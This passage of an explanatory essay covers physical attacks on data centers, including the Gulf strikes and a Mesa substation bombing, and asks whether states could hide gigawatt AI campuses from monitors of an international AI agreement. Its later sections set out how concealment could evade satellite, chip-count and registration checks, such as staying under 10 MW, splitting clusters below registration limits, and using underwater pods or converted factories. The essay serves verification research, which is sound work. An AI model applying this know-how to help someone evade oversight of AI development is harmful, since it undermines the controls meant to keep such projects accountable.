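Reports of later strikes are less certain than those of March 1. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE* mentions an alleged further strike on Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain around the start of April. Iran also said it had attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, Dubai's media office called the claim "fake news", then a day later acknowledged a response by the authorities. Resecurity reported that no physical damage had followed Iran's statements about Oracle and Stargate.

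On April 9, after a ceasefire, Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) still described the threat to data centers as active. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected physical attacks on data centers to become more common, in the Middle East and elsewhere, as AI becomes more important. An operator that had relied on secrecy in the Gulf could hardly do so again, because the locations of the damaged buildings were now public.

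### The substation in Mesa

In November 2026, prosecutors in Arizona announced charges against a 23-year-old man over an explosion at a substation in Mesa that supplies a nearby data center. They allege that he broke into the fenced site in the early hours of June 21 and set off an explosive device (The Phoenix Focal, *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage*, 2026). The man was badly burned and called emergency services himself. His trial is tentatively set for March 2027.

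The public evidence doesn't support counting this as an attack on a data center. The Phoenix Focal reports no motive and mentions the data center only as a customer of the substation. *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) also describes the connection between the two as power supply. The man may have been angry at the utility, or he may have had another reason that will come out at trial.

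If he wanted to harm the data center, its secrecy could have made little difference. The substation belongs to a utility, the Salt River Project, and substations are usually easy to recognize by their fences and high-voltage warnings. The arsonists in Berlin also didn't have to find any particular customer. A data center's operator can leave the building unmarked but can't easily disguise the equipment that other companies run to supply it.

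### Attacks that never happened

Supporters of secrecy can reply that this record leaves out the cases where secrecy worked. Someone who looked for an Amazon data center and gave up after failing to find it has committed no crime, so no court case describes the search. Anyone who attacks a chosen building must have found it first, so even if secrecy stopped 99 attackers out of 100, every deliberate attack on record would be by the one who found the building.

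Plots that the police discover early are better evidence of whether secrecy works, because the plotter may still be searching for a target when the investigation begins. The FBI knew about Pendley before he sent his list to the informant. If he had complained to the informant that he couldn't find Amazon's buildings, the case would have been evidence for secrecy. He apparently had no such trouble, but one case isn't enough to show that secrecy fails. If secrecy stopped half of those who searched, Pendley would still have had an even chance of finding his target. Ten out of ten plotters finding their targets would be far more convincing, since at that rate the chance would be about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰).

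Investigators could look for evidence of failed searches on phones and computers seized from suspects, which may show how long the suspects searched, what they found and whether they abandoned one target for another. They could also ask people convicted of such plots why they chose a particular building. Agents found notes and flashcards about the plan in Pendley's home, and such material might show whether secrecy hindered his search, although the public summaries don't.

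Operators' security records are another source of evidence. If secrecy works as its supporters describe, guards should sometimes meet people asking for an address or visiting the wrong building. Amazon could publish the number of such incidents without giving any locations. But a few suspicious visitors would not prove much, because most people who approach a fence are not planning an attack.

Researchers could also compare operators that disclose their locations, as Google does for some sites, with operators that don't. Suppose half of all data centers had public addresses, and the two halves were equally attractive to attackers and equally well guarded. If secrecy made no difference, the chance that the next five attackers would all choose sites with public addresses would be about 3% (0.5⁵). Such a result would therefore suggest that secrecy helps.

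The two clearest cases so far, Pendley's plot and the Gulf strikes, both involved Amazon, which hides its data centers' addresses. This weakens the case for secrecy, but a fair comparison with Amazon's competitors would have to account for its far larger number of data centers and its well-known name.

Even a clear difference in attacks between operators could mislead. If Amazon's secrecy sent an attacker to a competitor's building, the kind of switch RAND noted in 2004, Amazon would benefit but the public might not. To show that secrecy prevents attacks, researchers would have to find a fall in total attacks, including those on offices and power equipment.

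Business Insider's tracker, released in 2026, suddenly made hundreds of data centers much easier to find, which offers a chance to test whether secrecy had been stopping thieves and vandals. If it had, minor crime should rise at sites that had been obscure and stay about the same at sites that were already well known. Petty crime is common enough for a change to show up within a few years, but bombings are too rare. Outsiders would need incident records from operators, police or insurers to run this test.

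### What changed after the Gulf strikes

Amazon's most immediate advice to customers was to back up their data and move their work out of the region. Its guards, fences and cameras were meant to stop intruders on the ground and could not stop drones. Amazon also stopped publishing full details of the repairs and informed affected customers directly, heise online reported. This may have kept Iran from learning how much damage it had done, but Amazon may just as well have been trying to limit bad publicity.

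Other responses were mostly proposals. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy for the Biden administration, suggested that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defense. According to Capacity's *Are data centres becoming targets in modern warfare*, companies might begin to consider the risk of war when they choose sites, which they had rarely done before. Both measures would cost far more than leaving a sign off a building, but they could help even if an enemy knows the location.

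RUSI wanted governments to find out which essential services depend on which data centers, and where those data centers are. It found that most governments lack this information. Secrecy and poor record-keeping may therefore leave officials underprepared for an attack. Operators could give governments the details in confidence. RUSI also asked whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centers.

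Gulf states passed laws in the early 2020s requiring certain sensitive public data to stay in the country, according to Responsible Statecraft. During a war, an agency bound by such a law might be unable to follow Amazon's advice to move data abroad. Estonia prepared for this problem with a "data embassy", which keeps copies of government data abroad but under Estonian control.

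## Whether a gigawatt AI campus can be concealed

Nearly all the electricity a data center draws turns into heat, because the chips do no mechanical work and the light that leaves through the fiber cables carries almost no energy. A campus that draws a gigawatt therefore gives off about a gigawatt of heat.

The heat also has to get outdoors. Epoch AI explains that AI chips use too much power in too little space for a building to just blow warm air out of its sides. Instead, liquid carries the heat to equipment outside, which releases it as hot air or water vapor. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a gigawatt campus that relied on evaporation alone would need about 36 million liters of water a day. If it relied on air instead, and warmed that air by 15°C, it would have to move about 55,000 cubic meters every second. Both methods need a great deal of equipment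 in the open.

### What a gigawatt campus can't avoid producing

A gigawatt campus leaves other traces besides heat. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

| Trace | At Abilene | When outsiders could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 824 MW from the computers alone | As long as the site runs |
| Power supply | A planned 1.2 GW, at first from gas turbines on the site and later from the grid as well | From construction onward |
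| Land | 875 acres | From the first clearing |
| Workers | About 3,000 on site in July 2025 | During about two years of construction |
| Chips | The computing capacity of about a million Nvidia H100s, in thousands of racks | During deliveries, and in chip makers' sales |
| Money | $32 billion for construction and equipment | In company accounts and loans |

Hiding one sign of a campus can make another easier to detect. A campus with its own power plant doesn't need a conspicuous grid connection, but a gas plant that converts half its fuel's energy into electricity also releases a gigawatt of waste heat for every gigawatt of electricity it supplies.

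A gigawatt campus would not stand out in the national electricity statistics of a large country. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt is about 0.2% of the power generated in the United States and 0.1% in China, though about 3% in Britain. The campus would be much harder to hide locally, because it needs power lines and substations that could supply a city the size of Seattle.

Epoch AI considers the Manhattan Project a somewhat inapt comparison for the race to build advanced AI, because a gigawatt campus is much harder to keep secret. Thousands of construction workers come from many organizations, and vetting them all is difficult. Construction also takes long enough for satellites to photograph the site many times. xAI set up its first Colossus data center unusually fast, in a former appliance factory in Memphis, and even that reportedly took 122 days.

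### How small a site satellites can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be to escape detection by the monitors of an international AI agreement. It concludes that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, a hundredth of the power of a gigawatt campus, and that detection weakens sharply below 10 MW.

The reasoning is based on cooling equipment, which is more ordinary at smaller sites. The table gives the sites' sizes in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.

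| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious. A 100 kW data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container, with nothing on the outside to distinguish it from other containers.

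Joshua Clymer's data center classifier found every test site above 10 MW and missed the only four below that size, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW figure depends on this single analysis. They think it shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may do better than a public project.

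Finding known data centers in a test is also easier than searching a country for unknown ones. To use invented numbers, if a program wrongly flagged 1% of a country's million large buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check. False alarms are a serious problem in a search for 10 MW sites but a minor one in a search for a gigawatt campus, since very few buildings of any kind have that much cooling equipment.

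A gigawatt site is also easier to identify from its electricity use than a small one. A steady 10 MW load could belong to a paper mill, a chemical plant or a large hospital. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which could draw up to 500 MW. A gigawatt is twice that, so an investigator with access to utility records would have a short list of candidates.

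### When a state tries to hide a site

The 10 MW threshold assumes that nobody is deliberately hiding the site, so it doesn't establish what a determined government could conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten say they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also say researchers have studied deliberate concealment too little to be confident about its limits.

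In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. The largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider plausible would therefore use around an eighth of a gigawatt. Such a site could still matter, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, one of the leading models of 2025, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. But the computing power used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a hidden site of that size would soon fall behind.

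More efficient chips make a given amount of computing easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the computing that takes 824 MW at Abilene would take about 80 MW after five years and about 8 MW after ten, which is below the satellite threshold. A gigawatt campus would be no easier to hide in ten years than it is now, but a government might no longer need one to do what Abilene does today.

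### Counting the chips

Investigators can also look for hidden capacity by counting the chips that manufacturers have sold and subtracting those with known owners. This works even if the building is well disguised, and it is practical because few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

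Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates chip deliveries mainly from the revenue that companies such as Nvidia report. It then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its figures, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, put the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents and identify the owners of 15.7 million. That share is high largely because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity.

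Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. To hide a campus that size, a government would have to gather in one place practically all of the world's missing chips, estimated at one million H100-equivalents. That seems very unlikely, but the estimate is a judgment rather than a count. If the number were as high as 4.5 million, it would be enough for four Abilenes. The amount of computing power that could be hidden will probably also rise as companies install more chips. One million is 5% of the current total of 20.2 million, so if the total doubled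 and the untraced share stayed the same, two million would be missing.

Knowing who bought a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. The figures Koopmanschap and Barten used for China exclude smuggled chips. Trade records suggest how much can go unreported. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

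Smuggling on this scale makes the chip count less reliable, but it doesn't show that a giant hidden campus exists, since the smugglers presumably had many customers. A single site with 660,000 H100-equivalents would need about 530 to 860 MW, depending on the age of the chips, and would have the same problem with heat as any other campus.

Two cooperating governments could count chips more accurately than outsiders can. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China open chip makers' records and factories to each other's auditors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could then locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 300,000, less than a third of the number at Abilene. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* says that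 team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains, so the 98.5% estimate is less precise than it looks.

### Underground

Building a gigawatt campus in a mine would hide its floor space and much of its layout from cameras, but these are among the less revealing signs of a data center. The campus would still have to release its heat, which would take as much water or air as it would above ground, so some cooling equipment or a stream of warm water would have to reach the surface.

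Scher and Thiergart note that the methods for spotting excavation may not distinguish an underground data center from other underground construction. They add that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly. One such reactor could supply 100,000 H100s. A gigawatt campus would need several, and it would have to get rid of roughly three gigawatts of heat in total, because a reactor typically turns only about a third of its heat into electricity.

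Vibration sensors can detect underground activity, but they have to be near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculated that a large Chinese military complex might conceal an AI data center. Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but added that a government with such a program would try to hide the evidence. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence could never count against the idea. Heat is a better test, at least for the largest sites, because a government can't run a data center without producing it. A complex that showed no sign of releasing hundreds of megawatts of heat could still contain a small AI cluster, but probably not a gigawatt campus.

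### Underwater

The sea is the only hiding place that could also mask the heat. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could secretly train an AI model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods on the seabed. They estimated that the cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and need 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each. They concluded that in most open coastal waters the pods would warm the surface by less than its natural temperature variation, so thermal satellites would probably miss them.

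Nobody has built an underwater data center close to a gigawatt. Microsoft's Project Natick, the best-known trial, kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020 and used 240 kilowatts. A Chinese company's data center off Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, but it is only partly submerged. At 2 MW per pod, a gigawatt would take 500 pods.

Maintenance is the main obstacle to putting a campus underwater. Fewer than 1% of Natick's servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but AI training uses thousands of chips on the same calculation, so a fault in one connection can interrupt all of them. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land often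 fix such faults by unplugging or cleaning a part, which they can't do inside a sealed pod. A state could install spare connections instead, but this would be expensive and involve long delays.

Building the cluster would also be more conspicuous than running it. A gigawatt would require hundreds of pods and a fleet of ships to install them. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same skills as large pods. About 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a cluster would need. Satellites can watch the shipyards and track the ships. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could hide a cluster undersea if it cared more about secrecy than cost, but that hiding a data center underground or in an industrial building would be easier.

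### Ordinary industrial buildings

Teague and colleagues think a disguised industrial building is the easiest way to conceal a campus. Trucks can deliver the equipment in ordinary shipments, and people going to work there don't look unusual. Using an existing building is also faster, as Colossus showed, and avoids putting up a large structure in view of satellites.

A big factory may also have cooling towers already, so Koopmanschap and Barten's clue, cooling towers beside a small building, wouldn't apply. This disguise seems plausible for a data center of tens of megawatts, and perhaps for one of 100 or more. That fits their conclusion that they can't rule out hidden sites of that size.

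Hiding a data center in a converted factory works much less well for a gigawatt campus. Few factories use so much power, and those that do, such as the largest aluminum smelters, are well known. A government that converted one would have to add far more cooling equipment than the factory had needed, and comparing new satellite images with older ones would reveal the addition. If the factory were a smelter, its workers and customers would also notice that it had stopped producing metal. At Colossus, the building looked ordinary, but the gas turbines beside it were clearly visible from the air.

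### Many small linked sites

A gigawatt campus could also be split into 100 sites of 10 MW or 1,000 sites of 1 MW, which together would have the same chips. The cooling equipment at each 1 MW site could pass for that of a hospital or a supermarket.

Having more sites also creates more chances of discovery. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each site has a 99% chance of staying hidden for a year, independently of the others. The chance that every site stays hidden is then about 37% for 100 sites (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 0.004% for 1,000 sites (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Finding one site would not necessarily expose the rest, but its staff, suppliers and network connections might lead investigators to others.

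Splitting the computers among several sites makes it harder to train a large model, because the chips have to work together and can exchange data far faster within one building than over the internet. The largest successful decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Splitting up the computers is much less of a problem for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of a finished model.

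How finely an evader has to split the chips depends on what governments monitor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has proposed that countries register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. An evader would have to split Abilene's capacity into more than 60,000 clusters to stay within that limit.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates training a model over the internet on many separate clusters of chips. The simulation showed that someone could use thousands of chips without registering them by keeping each cluster below the registration threshold. MIRI therefore added a limit on each cluster's memory, which it says would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many clusters. A secret project to train a leading model would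 then need tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would report the project.

MIRI has an interest in showing that its proposal is enforceable, but the staffing problem is real under almost any assumptions. The problem is much smaller without an agreement like the one MIRI proposes. A state that had to hide only from satellites could spread a gigawatt across a few hundred sites of a few megawatts each.

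### The largest sites are not secret

American operators generally announce their biggest campuses themselves, because they need investors, customers and a power supply, and a giant campus is good publicity. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center by IT power is Amazon's 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon is usually secretive about its locations, but it has promoted this project, which serves Anthropic.

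Almost all the gigawatt campuses found so far belong to companies that weren't trying to hide them. These finds don't show how often a search would find a campus that a government had worked to conceal, and any successfully concealed campus would be missing from the record. Heat and chip counts are stronger evidence. A campus gives off heat whether or not its owner cooperates, and several hidden campuses would leave a large gap in the chip count.

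### What a visible campus still hides

Even when everyone can see a campus, its tenant, chips and workload may still be secret. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI acknowledges on its website that a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much.

The uncertainty is much larger for a whole company. Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, which it divides among its AI laboratory (Google DeepMind), its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts DeepMind's share at the end of 2025 between 1 million and 2.5 million. The gap between those figures is larger than Abilene's entire capacity and doesn't depend on Google concealing any buildings.

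A government that wanted to keep a gigawatt AI project secret would probably do better to run it inside a campus that already has an innocent explanation. Satellites would show the campus working normally. To learn what the computers were doing, a rival would need inspectors, monitoring equipment on the site or a source among the staff.
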